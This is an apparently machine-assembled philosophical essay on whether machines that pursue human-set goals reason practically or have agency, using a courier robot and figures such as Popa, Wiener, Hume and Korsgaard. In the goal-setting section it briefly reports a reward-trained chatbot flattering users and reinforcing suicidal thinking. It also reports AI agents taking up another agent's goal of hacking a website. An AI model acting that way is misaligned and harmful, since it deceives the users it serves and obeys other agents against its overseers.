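# Whether machines can be genuine practical reasoners when people set their goals

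## What practical reasoning is and how a machine makes a decision

Practical reasoning settles what to do rather than what to believe. Philosophers have mostly studied it in human beings, but machines now do something that at least resembles it. Navigation software picks a route, health software picks advice for a patient, and AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) pick the next step towards what somebody asked for. In most of these cases, people set the goal and the machine finds a way to reach it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine in that position reasons practically in its own right or only carries out part of a person's reasoning. The answer matters for responsibility, because a person who merely uses a tool is responsible for what the tool does.

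### Settling what to do

A driver who asks whether the motorway has jammed is reasoning theoretically. She wants a true belief, and evidence can settle the question. If she asks whether to take the motorway, she is reasoning practically, and she needs to weigh the reasons for going that way as well as the evidence. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) add in *Practical Reason* that both kinds of reasoning start from a person's existing attitudes and change some of them, but theoretical reasoning changes beliefs, while practical reasoning changes intentions.

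Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On a narrow view, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and forming the intention is a further step that isn't reasoning. Others hold that it ends in the intention, or in the action itself, a view many associate with Aristotle. A person can have the belief without forming the intention, as in Wallace and Kiesewetter's example of someone who judges that they should go back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. For machines, the dispute affects which systems make a fair test. A route planner that displays "take the motorway" and leaves the driving to a person reaches only something like a belief. A driverless van that works out the same answer and then sets off goes all the way to action, so it makes a fair test on any of these views.

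All practical reasoning starts from something the agent is trying to achieve. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake and uses to judge its other goals. A sub-goal is one it adopts only because it helps to reach a further goal. For example, someone with an infection drives to the pharmacy to get medicine, and gets the medicine to be well again. If the infection clears up by itself, they no longer have a reason to make the trip, but they still have a reason to want to be well. This difference is a rough test of which goal is final.

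A machine can make high-level choices and still be pursuing a goal that a person set. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, points out that most people let a map application choose the route, and asks whether they would let the car choose the destination. The car might recognise that its passenger's ultimate objective is to eat, and pick the restaurant. That would transfer a lot of control to the car, but the restaurant would still be a sub-goal, because the passenger's wish for dinner would make one restaurant a better choice than another.

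### A courier robot chooses a road

The usual model of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on its rivals, calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to ends. It has shaped AI as well. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) links the notion of an agent in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work to the formal model of an agent that maximises utility. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent can rank its options. The agent multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome if it performs the act, and adds up the results:

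$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $A$ is an act, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of an outcome given the act, and $U(o)$ is its utility. The agent then performs the act with the highest total. This set-up already contains the distinction between final goals and sub-goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes outcomes as what the agent prefers non-instrumentally and acts as what it prefers instrumentally, for the outcomes they bring.

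Suppose a courier robot has a parcel to deliver and can take one of two roads. The motorway gives it a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and costs 3 in tolls and fuel. The back road gives it a 0.7 chance and costs nothing. Arriving late is worth zero, and the company that owns the robot has to say what arriving on time is worth.

| Value of arriving on time | Motorway | Back road | Road the robot takes |
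|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Back road |
| 15 | 0.9 × 15 − 3 = 10.5 | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 | Either |
| 20 | 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | Motorway |

The robot takes the back road when people set the number to 10 and the motorway when they set it to 20. The robot does the calculation, but the roads, the traffic and the program are the same in both cases, so the number people set determines which route it takes.

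The company changed the robot's choice without changing its own ranking of the outcomes. With punctuality at 10 or at 20, the best outcome is to arrive on time by the back road, then on time by the motorway, then late by the back road, then late by the motorway. Only the differences in value between them changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. If being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and being dry and unburdened 10, taking the umbrella beats leaving it by 5 to 4. If the values are 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same but leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. Scaling all the values up together, however, does not change the choice. If the courier company doubles the value of punctuality to 20 and the cost of the motorway to 6, the back road scores 14 and the motorway 12, so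 the robot takes the back road again. The company is therefore setting how much money punctuality is worth.

The robot still does more than arithmetic. Suppose it estimates the probabilities itself from traffic reports, and learns of roadworks that cut the motorway's chance of getting it there on time from 0.9 to 0.8. With punctuality still at 20, the motorway now scores 13 against the other route's 14, so the robot changes its route although the company has changed nothing. The robot's information can therefore change the decision, just as the company's number can. But no step in the robot's program works out how much punctuality is worth, so new evidence can't change the 20.

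The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility theory lists four sources of trouble for the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Wallace and Kiesewetter add that sensible people often settle for an option that is good enough. A courier robot built along any of these lines would behave differently, but it would still need some setting that facts about the roads don't determine, such as a threshold for "good enough" or a degree of caution. Ordinarily, somebody at the company would choose that setting too.

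### Deciding, reasoning and being an agent

The example of the courier robot helps distinguish three questions that writers on AI often treat as one: whether a machine decides, whether it reasons, and whether it is a full agent, meaning one that pursues its own goals.

In a modest sense, the robot decides. It had two roads available, and a process inside it compared them and picked one. The philosopher Elena Popa uses the word this way in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes software that monitors a patient's mental health and "may decide" to overestimate the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. Popa still holds that the goal behind the decision belongs to the designers.

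*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) rejects the claim that AI systems "decide". It argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative course of action, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, whereas AI systems get their intentions from outside and behave either deterministically or with randomness that developers built in. Much of this is a fair case against full agency, but it does not show that AI systems cannot decide. The courier robot's choice depends on its comparison even if that comparison would come out the same way every time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, errs in the opposite direction by inferring that AI agents already have goals and decisions "of their own" from the fact that people cannot perfectly control them. Lack of control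 is a poor test of whether goals are an agent's own, since a car with failed brakes is also out of control and has no goals.

It is harder to tell whether the robot reasons, because its behaviour alone doesn't settle the question. A cruder robot with the single rule "always take the motorway" would drive exactly as the calculating robot does when punctuality is worth 20. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that if one infers preferences from behaviour, almost any choice can pass for an attempt to maximise utility. Unlike the cruder robot, the calculating robot stores probabilities and values, and a change in either can change its route. If reasoning takes attitudes as its input, the remaining question is whether these stored numbers amount to beliefs and preferences. Some philosophers require genuine mental representations. Daniel Dennett, whose position Popa discusses, required only that one can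 predict and explain the system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, "whatever its innards". The courier robot easily meets Dennett's requirement but may well fail the stricter one.

The word "agent" confuses the last question more than it helps. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers that their technical term means something rather different from agency in philosophy and ethics. In the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes as a starting point, an agent is anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. *Validity Is What You Need* describes another sense, the "agent-for", which acts for a purpose that matters to somebody else, as an estate agent does when selling a client's house. The courier robot is an agent in both senses, but neither sense implies that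 it has a goal of its own.

The three questions are partly connected. Utrecht University's *Understanding agency, normativity and reasoning*, a short statement of the problem, observes that reasoning seems to require some form of agency and that agency seems to require some capacity for reasoning. If so, anyone who grants that the robot reasons must also grant that it has some form of agency, though possibly one that falls far short of full agency.

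### How a goal gets into a machine

The company gave the courier robot its goal by typing in a number, which is the simplest case. A machine can get a goal in at least four ways, and they leave people with different amounts of control over what the machine ends up pursuing.

A programmer can write the objective down. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, had a very short objective that gave it a point for each win and took one away for each loss. The courier robot's 10 or 20 is also a written objective, and anyone with access to the program can read it.

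Engineers can also train the machine with reward. The robot makes thousands of practice runs, and its score goes up when it arrives on time and down when it pays a toll. A learning procedure then strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score. People choose the reward, but training sometimes produces tendencies that nobody intended. *How to Count AIs* describes a version of ChatGPT that learned that positive responses to users brought reward. It began to flatter users, encouraging their dangerous ideas and reinforcing paranoid and suicidal thinking.

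A third way is by example. Engineers could train the robot on records of the company's human drivers so that it drives as they did, without anyone stating a goal. The robot would pick up the drivers' aims and habits together, with no labels to tell them apart. If the drivers avoided the motorway because they disliked it, the robot would avoid it too.

Finally, someone can give an instruction while the machine is in use, as when a dispatcher types that a parcel is urgent. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls a system's propensity to follow the goals a user specifies "user-alignment". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, and programs now routinely call other programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face.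 The goal came from another AI agent, not from a human.

A single system may get its goals in several of these ways. Developers typically train a chatbot on examples of human writing and then with reward, and users later give it instructions. A chatbot may have no equivalent of the courier robot's number, which one can find and trace to the person who typed it.

### Grades of agency, kinds of autonomy

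Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have tended to use human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler agents. The notion of minimal agency gives a positive description of them. A system has minimal agency if it is distinct from its surroundings and does something in them by itself, according to some goal or norm. This does not require mental representations, so an animal or a machine can have minimal agency. Popa prefers this account to Floridi and Sanders's, which also does not require mental representations, because theirs leaves out goals and norms.

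An agent has full agency when it acts to pursue its own goals. Popa attributes full agency to adult humans but not to AI systems, because people set the systems' goals.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give this description of minimal agency in *Defining Agency*, but only as an uncontroversial starting point. They also require a system to distinguish itself from its environment without an observer's help, to be the active source of what it does, and to follow a norm that arises from its own organisation. A bacterium swimming towards food meets these conditions, but the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease do not, because no norm guides them, even though they come from the person. Robots tend to fall short on the third condition because an observer or designer sets the standard for their success. The courier robot therefore has minimal agency on Popa's reading but probably not on Barandiaran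 and colleagues', so anyone who says that machines are "at least minimal agents" has to specify which reading they mean.

In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found that writers on artificial life use "autonomous" for two quite separate properties. The claim that modern machines are autonomous therefore doesn't by itself settle whose goals they pursue.

Behavioural autonomy means working without human intervention, including finding one's own way to a goal. It comes in degrees, and a machine can have a great deal of it even if a designer chose its goal.

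A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does when it rebuilds its own membrane. Froese and colleagues point out that no current robot is autonomous by this standard, because a robot's existence as a unit does not depend on what it does.

Moral philosophers also use "autonomy" to mean self-legislation, in which an agent gives itself the principle it acts on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces this use to Kant. The courier robot has only behavioural autonomy. It could drive for a month without help, but a factory made its parts, mechanics change its tyres, and it would still be the same robot if it never delivered another parcel.

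## The argument that machine decisions are parts of human plans

The courier company decides what punctuality is worth, and the robot works out which road to take. It is natural to conclude that the robot's decision belongs to the company's plan, much as looking up a train time belongs to a traveller's plan. The argument for this conclusion has four steps:

1. People set the standard by which a machine ranks its options, and they set it to serve their own interests.
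2. When one party decides by another's standard, the decision is a step in the other's practical reasoning.
3. A full agent pursues its own goals.
4. So the machine is not a full agent.

Suppose the company values punctuality at 20 because late parcels lose it customers. When the robot picks the motorway, it finishes reasoning that the company began. The company decided how much punctuality is worth, and the robot works out that the motorway is the best way to achieve it given that value, so it takes the motorway. If the robot has no goals besides the company's, it is not a full agent, though it may still be a minimal one.

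The argument has a gap, because an employee can work towards a goal that an employer set and also care about it for its own sake. Step 4 follows only if we add the premise that a goal people give a machine for their own purposes is not also the machine's own. Much of the dispute is about that premise.

### Popa's mental-health monitor

Popa gave the fullest version of the argument in 2021. She starts from behavioural autonomy, because engineers often treat autonomy as a condition of agency. A chatbot with a fixed stock of replies is autonomous only in the sense that it runs without anyone intervening. Her mental-health monitor is arguably more autonomous, because its designers don't list every worrying thing a patient might type. The software learns to treat certain inputs as warning signs, and a warning sign sets off a plan, such as suggesting a helpline.

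Popa then looks at the purpose of each of these steps. The monitor suggests the helpline so that the patient will seek help, and it encourages the patient to seek help so that their well-being will improve. The designers supplied that last goal. Their aims also explain why the monitor overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. Overestimating is sensible because the designers wanted to promote help-seeking, not because of how the software works. If they had mainly wanted to reduce calls to an overstretched crisis line, the same evidence might have justified underestimating the risk.

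Popa answers the objection that some machines can set their own goals by arguing that these would be sub-goals, which help the machine reach the higher-level goal in its design. Suppose the monitor, without being told to, starts prompting the patient to write something every evening because regular entries improve its estimates. If writing in the evening kept the patient awake and made their condition worse, the monitor would have reason to stop, so the prompting is a sub-goal by the test applied to the trip to the pharmacy. Popa extends the point to artificial life forms that might one day reproduce.

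In support, Popa cites a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey, which found that most approaches to machine autonomy did not demonstrate machines identifying their own goals. The review is now dated, but her reply doesn't depend on it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats finding sub-goals as part of ordinary problem-solving. Its example is a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way instead of just the end goal. A machine could become much better at finding sub-goals without acquiring a final goal that nobody gave it.

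Her claim that *every* self-set goal would be a sub-goal is harder to defend. When ChatGPT learned to flatter its users, the flattery served the reward the developers had set up, but not the helpfulness that reward was meant to measure. It counts as a sub-goal of "the goal set by design" only if that phrase refers to the reward rather than to helpfulness.

Popa grants the monitor minimal agency because it behaves as if it were following a goal. Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein would say that she concedes too much. In their view the monitor is merely an artefact, and causes explain everything it does, even if people describe it as wanting things. Popa replies that a hammer's shape makes its use obvious, whereas the causal chain inside a machine-learning system is long and partly unintelligible, so people have to mention the system's goals to explain what it does. This is a good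 reason to keep talking about goals but a weaker reason to credit the machine with agency, because on her own account the goals that explain its behaviour are the designers'.

### Samuel's reply to Wiener

The argument is much older than current AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and can be dangerous for that reason.

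Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and choose the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to examine past games and calculate which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

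Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will. He wrote that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are very close to Popa's sub-goals.

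Step 1, the claim that people set the standard, is false of the checkers program if "standard" means the weights it uses to rank moves, because the program adjusts those weights itself. But it adjusts them according to whether they correlate with winning, and it cannot evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. Samuel's position holds if "standard" means winning, which the program uses to evaluate the weights.

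Wiener could have accepted that. He assumed that people supply a machine's purpose when he warned them to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The goal remains the owner's, but he lacks the information to intervene in time. Wiener was worried about foresight and control, which people can lose even when they chose the machine's goal.

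Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many philosophers would reject this choice because they think that people have wills even though human decisions have physical causes. If they are right, being mechanical does not prevent a machine from having a will, and Samuel's argument has to rest on the programmer having supplied the goal.

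Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, he endorsed its conclusion that the danger of machines lay in human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will (Samuel, 1981). He said Wiener had held that view in 1952 and only later became obsessed with the dangers of automation.

### Descriptions that leave out the designers

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a way of describing agents without reference to their designers' goals. Their method uses "levels of abstraction". As Popa explains it, a level of abstraction is a collection of features to observe, each with a defined set of possible values. Standard theories describe agents at a level that suits adult humans. Floridi and Sanders argued that, at a more abstract level, a system is an agent if it has three features: it and its environment affect each other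 (interactivity), it can operate without outside influence (autonomy), and it learns from earlier interactions (adaptability). On their view, an artificial system with these features can even be a moral agent.

A courier robot that learns from its past trips would plausibly have all three features, since it responds to traffic, drives without help and improves its estimates. The origin of the 20 is not one of the features being observed, so the answer is the same whether the company typed the number in or the robot arrived at it on its own.

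Deborah Johnson objected in 2006 that a description of artificial systems leaves out something central if it omits that people design them and use them in a social setting. She called computer systems moral entities but not moral agents. Fabio Tollon's article in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains her reasoning that a search engine, unlike a hammer, which contains no specification of any task, has its makers' intentions built in, and that those intentions supply the reasons for what it does. Johnson and Miller took the objection further in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008). In passages that Popa quotes, they describe computer systems as "always tethered" to human beings and suggest that it begs the question to claim that moral concepts can be reduced to another level of abstraction.

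Johnson and Miller are right that leaving a fact out of a description doesn't make it irrelevant. A level of abstraction that suits asking whether the robot learns may be useless for asking whose goal it serves. But being tethered to other people can't be enough to rule out full agency, because everyone is tethered to parents, teachers and employers. Johnson and Miller need a more specific relation to rule it out for machines.

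Johnson's later work with Merel Noorman, which Tollon also discusses, compares a stockbroker acting for a client with an online trading platform that now does the same job. The client still wants the shares, and only the means of getting them have changed. This illustrates step 2 well. But the stockbroker was a full agent while acting for the client, so acting for someone can't be what disqualifies the platform. Johnson and Noorman add that the designers' intentions fix the range of things a machine can do, whereas human action is not determined in that way. Their case against the platform therefore depends on a view about human freedom as well as on whom the platform serves.

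Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, used learning systems to test Floridi and Sanders's view. They compared an agent that follows a table it cannot modify with one that can modify its table completely. They assign the designer full responsibility in the first case and "strong" responsibility in the second, even if the second agent meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions. The change from full to "strong" responsibility suggests that learning makes some difference.

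### Popa against the responsibility gap

That difference worried Andreas Matthias, who observed in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine can in principle no longer predict its behaviour, and so cannot be held responsible. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

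Popa reconstructs how he thinks the gap arises. Programmers create "software organisms" whose exact code they don't know and can't check for errors. The machine's surroundings come to shape its behaviour more than its initial state does. Programming, training and operation blur together, and nobody can control everything the machine does.

Popa thinks the gap comes from a poor description of the machine. Anyone who looks only at the sequence of operations will find it opaque and lose sight of the people involved. She would ask which human goals the machine was meant to fulfil, and which other norms and values it should not undermine. People can usually answer these questions even when they can't follow the code, provided the designers are open about their goals. If a company secretly pursues a goal other than the one it states, she expects regulators to notice and hold the company to account.

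She applies this to two of Matthias's cases and one of her own. A Mars rover that has learned its own way of exploring falls into a hole. This defeats the goal of exploring the planet, so the engineers should have considered such accidents, and a later design could include better sensors or a second machine to help. A toy robot learns to run around the flat and collides with a child, injuring them. It may have been entertaining the child, as its makers intended, but it violated a safety norm that they should have built in. In the third case, the mental-health monitor concludes too early that a patient has recovered and recommends nothing further, and the patient relapses. The monitor has failed at its task, so it needs better programming or training.

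These answers are convincing about what the designers should do next, but less so about who was to blame for the first accident, which was Matthias's question. Popa admits that the designers may not anticipate the rover's fall the first time, and she agrees with Matthias that nobody should be blamed for what they did not fully control. Her answers therefore leave the gap he identified largely open for accidents that no reasonable designer could have foreseen.

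Popa's argument is stronger for accidents that people could have prevented without predicting the machine's every move. The toy's makers could have tested it around furniture and dummies. A doctor could have judged that a particular patient needed more than software. She therefore spreads responsibility across designers, clinicians and the institutions that approve such systems. She also writes that on Matthias's view the monitor would be responsible for the missed relapse. That seems to misread him, since a responsibility gap is a case in which no one can properly be held responsible, and his claim that the manufacturer is not to blame does not imply that the machine is.

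Even if Popa's reply to Matthias succeeded completely, it would not establish step 4. Popa says that only humans are responsible, because only they set the goals. But a contract killer pursues a goal that a client set, and the client's guilt does not reduce the killer's. So the designers' responsibility does not by itself show that the machine has none, or that it is not a full agent. To show either, Popa has to rely on her separate claim that the monitor's goals are not its own.

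### Three readings of "bounded by human interests"

People sometimes sum up the argument by saying that machine decisions are bounded by human interests. This can mean that people supplied the goal, that people judge the decision by human interests, or that people have the authority to change the goal or stop the machine. In the courier example, the company fills all three roles, which makes them easy to confuse.

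Suppose the company closes its delivery business and sells the robot to a leasing firm. The firm rents it to a hospital, which uses it to carry medicines. The firm keeps the only password to the settings, and nobody changes the 20.

| Reading | Who fills the role now | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal came from | The courier company, which typed in the 20 | 1 |
| What people judge the decision by | The hospital, which needs its medicines on time | 2 |
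| Who may change the goal or stop the machine | The leasing firm, which has the password | 3, with the extra premise about ownership |

The origin of a machine's goal supports step 1, but on its own it does little to show whether the machine is a full agent. In *Normgiving Technology?*, a 2024 paper on what "autonomy" means for people and machines, Gransche points out that people also find their goals and rules in society and tradition. A rule can be self-given even if the person did not invent it. If having a goal from outside disqualified a machine from full agency, it would disqualify most people too.

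Step 2 relies on the standard by which people judge the decision, but after the sale the robot still decides by the courier company's number. Taken literally, step 2 would make each delivery of medicine a step in the reasoning of a company that no longer wants anything delivered. The delivery more plausibly belongs to the hospital's plan, because the hospital is using the robot. But using something isn't enough to make its decisions part of the user's plan. A beekeeper judges a hive by its honey, but the bees' foraging is not a step in the beekeeper's reasoning. A decision is part of someone's plan only if that person's purpose has some influence on how the decider ranks its options. The hospital has that influence only in the sense that it looked at a robot with a setting of 20 and found it good enough.

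The third reading concerns what would make a goal the machine's own. According to Gransche, a machine can choose strategies, routes and means for carrying out an order, but cannot reject or change the order. A fully autonomous car could question its destination, and might say that it would rather not go to Munich today. People can refuse goals in this way, so a goal they adopt from their parents can still be their own.

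This reading also confuses other people's power to stop an agent with the agent's own power to revise its goal. A prisoner's guards can stop nearly everything he tries to do, but his goals are still his. In Wiener's bottle factory, the owner fails to stop the machine in time, but that failure doesn't give the machine the ability to reconsider whether the world needs more bottles. Whether a goal is an agent's own therefore depends much more on whether the agent can revise it than on whether others can stop the agent. The third reading is the best support for the missing premise, but it makes the conclusion depend on what machines can do, which engineers may change.

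Some philosophers would object earlier, at step 3. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, contrasts two views of agency. On the "mechanistic" view, which she illustrates with the work of Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. List and Pettit don't restrict where the second kind of state comes from, and their standard example is a simple robot. On the "volitional" view, for which Dai draws on Charles Taylor, an agent actively makes decisions according to its own internal desires, and she concludes that AI does not qualify.

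Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that philosophers tend to side with the second view and deny agency to AI systems until those systems can deliberate about goals they set themselves, though she doubts that the line is absolute. Since "full agency" here means pursuing one's own goals, List and Pettit need not call step 3 false. They could say that the courier robot is already an agent and ask why full agency should matter.

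### What the word "usually" concedes

Popa presents her argument as a conceptual claim about what agency in AI is, and calls the connection between human goals and AI behaviour inevitable. In a more cautious version, machine decisions are only *usually* subordinate to human plans. That version is a generalisation about the machines people have built so far and the uses they have for them.

People have good reasons to keep the generalisation true. Gransche remarks that a car with the authority to refuse its passengers would no longer be useful. Some people also want to make the generalisation a rule. *Human Control Principle* (Conn, 2017) discusses the principle that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, and should do so to accomplish "human-chosen objectives". Such a principle would have little point if machines could not serve any other objectives.

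The exceptions covered by "usually" depend on how the argument is read. If it is about where goals come from, the exceptions are goals that a machine may pick up from an accident of training or from another machine, as the agents that took up hacking Hugging Face did. If it is about the standard people use to judge decisions, the exceptions are machine decisions that serve nobody's plan. If it is about control, the exceptions are machines that may act too fast for anyone to redirect them, which is what Wiener feared.

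With this concession, the conclusion also no longer follows from the premises. Steps 1 and 2 are about decisions, but step 4 is about the machine. If all of a machine's decisions serve people's goals, and those goals are not also its own, then it is not a full agent. If only most of them do, it could still be a full agent, as are many people who spend most of their waking hours on an employer's goals. The machine might make its remaining decisions in pursuit of its own goals.

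A machine's decisions might also pursue nobody's goals. Suppose a memory fault in the courier robot changes the value of punctuality from 20 to 2,000. With the original chances of arriving on time, 0.9 by motorway and 0.7 by the back road, the robot would have paid a motorway toll of up to 4 before the fault, and it will now pay up to 400. No person chose the new value, and it serves no one's interests, but the robot didn't choose it either and still has no way to question whether a parcel is worth the toll.

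## Reasoning about means without choosing ends

The courier robot can't question what a parcel is worth, and according to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, no one can do that by reason alone. If he was right, a machine that finds means to goals people gave it may reason as fully as people do, even though this inability looks like a serious defect. Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant disagree, and some doubt that such a machine reasons practically at all. Both sides usually call goals "ends".

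### Hume on what reason can do

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. He used "passion" for desires and aversions as well as emotions.

Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. One deals with abstract relations, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up his accounts, but only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The other kind deals with causes and effects. It can show that one thing leads to another, but this knowledge won't move someone who is indifferent to both. Hume concluded that the impulse to act comes from a passion, and that reason only directs it. Since reason can't produce an impulse, it can't produce one that would hold a passion back. This argument supports his famous remark that reason "is, and ought only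 to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that a passion can't conflict with reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but anger, like thirst, doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, he thought, the mistake is in the belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to be delicious will stop longing for it when they learn that it isn't. But in his view, someone who has no false beliefs and would still rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch their finger has made no error of reasoning.

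The courier robot fits this account well. The value of punctuality plays the role of a passion, and the probabilities that of reason. When roadworks made the motorway less reliable, the robot changed its route, just as Hume said our actions change when our reasoning about causes does. No traffic report could show that 20 was the wrong value for punctuality, or that the 2,000 produced by the memory fault is wrong. On Hume's view, a person who knew all the facts and would still pay 400 to make a parcel more punctual would be eccentric, but reason couldn't correct them either.

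However, the robot may lack passions. Hume thought that the prospect of pleasure or pain gives rise to our desires, and the robot only stores a number. If it has no passions, its calculation is like the merchant's arithmetic, which serves a desire outside the arithmetic. The desire would be the company's, and the robot would be doing part of the company's reasoning.

A defender of the robot could appeal to what Hume called calm passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children. These produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason, and we know them mainly by their effects. The robot's number also has effects. But Hume thought calm passions were real passions felt only faintly, which doesn't show that a state with no feeling at all could be a passion. *Against All Reason?* (Finlay 2023) describes Hume's position as the view that genuine practical reason is just theoretical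 reason in the service of desire. The robot can plausibly do the theoretical reasoning, so on this view the doubt is whether it desires anything.

### Korsgaard on being bound to take the means

Most philosophers accept that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asked what makes this requirement binding, and concluded that it could not bind anyone unless reason also guided the choice of ends.

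Suppose a woman decides to have a bad tooth treated, but she dreads the dentist and stays at home on the morning of the appointment. She seems to have failed to do something that reason required of her. Korsgaard starts from the premise that a requirement can guide people only if they can break it. On the Humean view, the woman's end is whatever she wants most, and her actions show what that is. Since she stayed at home, she must have wanted to avoid the dentist more than she wanted the treatment. Her end was then to avoid the dentist, and she took the means to it by staying at home. If every apparent failure turns out this way, she can't break the requirement, and so it can't guide her.

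Some rationalists would say that the requirement is a truth she can recognise by reason. Korsgaard objects that this doesn't explain how the requirement moves her. The woman could recognise the truth, as she might recognise a truth about geometry, and still need an explanation of why it should get her out of the house.

Korsgaard therefore follows Kant, who held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, so far as they are rational. To will an end is to commit oneself to it, not just to want it. The woman commits herself to having the tooth treated, and so to whatever the treatment takes. By staying at home, she breaks a requirement she imposed on herself. This is why Korsgaard says the requirement rests on the agent's autonomy, meaning self-legislation.

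Korsgaard departs furthest from Hume in the last step of her argument. The woman's commitment has to hold even on the morning when she no longer feels like going. If her desires were the only source of her ends, she could escape the requirement by dropping the end whenever the means became unpleasant, so she also needs some reason to keep the end. In a summary of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard concludes that the principle of taking the means "cannot stand alone" because it applies only if other principles direct us to adopt certain ends.

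This last step is the easiest to doubt. Someone who takes up the ukulele on a whim and never practises out of laziness has let themselves down, even though no principle required them to take it up. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, raises a related problem about what he calls cleverness, which people can show in pursuing ends they think are bad. A smoker who has decided, against her better judgement, to have a cigarette at midnight may plan efficiently how to get one. Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than having a strong desire, but he doesn't think that choosing an end means endorsing it. On his account, the requirement comes from consistency among beliefs. The smoker believes that she can have her cigarette, that she can have it only if she sets out for the shop, and that she doesn't intend to set out. These beliefs are inconsistent whether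 or not smoking is a good idea.

Finlay is more sceptical. According to the abstract of *Against All Reason?*, it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with a requirement to take the means to their ends, and possible for them to violate it. Finlay argues that some versions of the requirement meet the first condition and some meet the second, but none, including Korsgaard's, meets both. If he is right, there may be no such requirement for people or machines to meet.

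### The robot on the wrong road

Suppose punctuality is worth 20, which makes the motorway the better road, but a steering fault sends the robot down the back road. The robot has failed to take the best means to its goal, so a machine can fail in this way. But this failure looks more like a breakdown than like the woman's failure to go to the dentist, because nothing in the robot was holding it to the motorway.

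Engineers could change that by having the robot store its plan, check its position against the plan, and turn round when the two don't match. It would then have something like a persisting intention, a record of what the intention requires, and a way to detect a conflict between them. If the stored states count as beliefs and intentions at all, the robot would have much of what Wallace's account requires.

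The monitoring program keeps the robot to its plan, but no part of the robot gives it a reason to keep its goal, which Korsgaard's account requires. If someone changes the 20 to 10, the robot drops the motorway and the monitoring program helps it stick to the back road. Unlike the woman, who could ask herself why she should care less about her tooth today than she did yesterday, the robot can't ask why it should now care less about punctuality.

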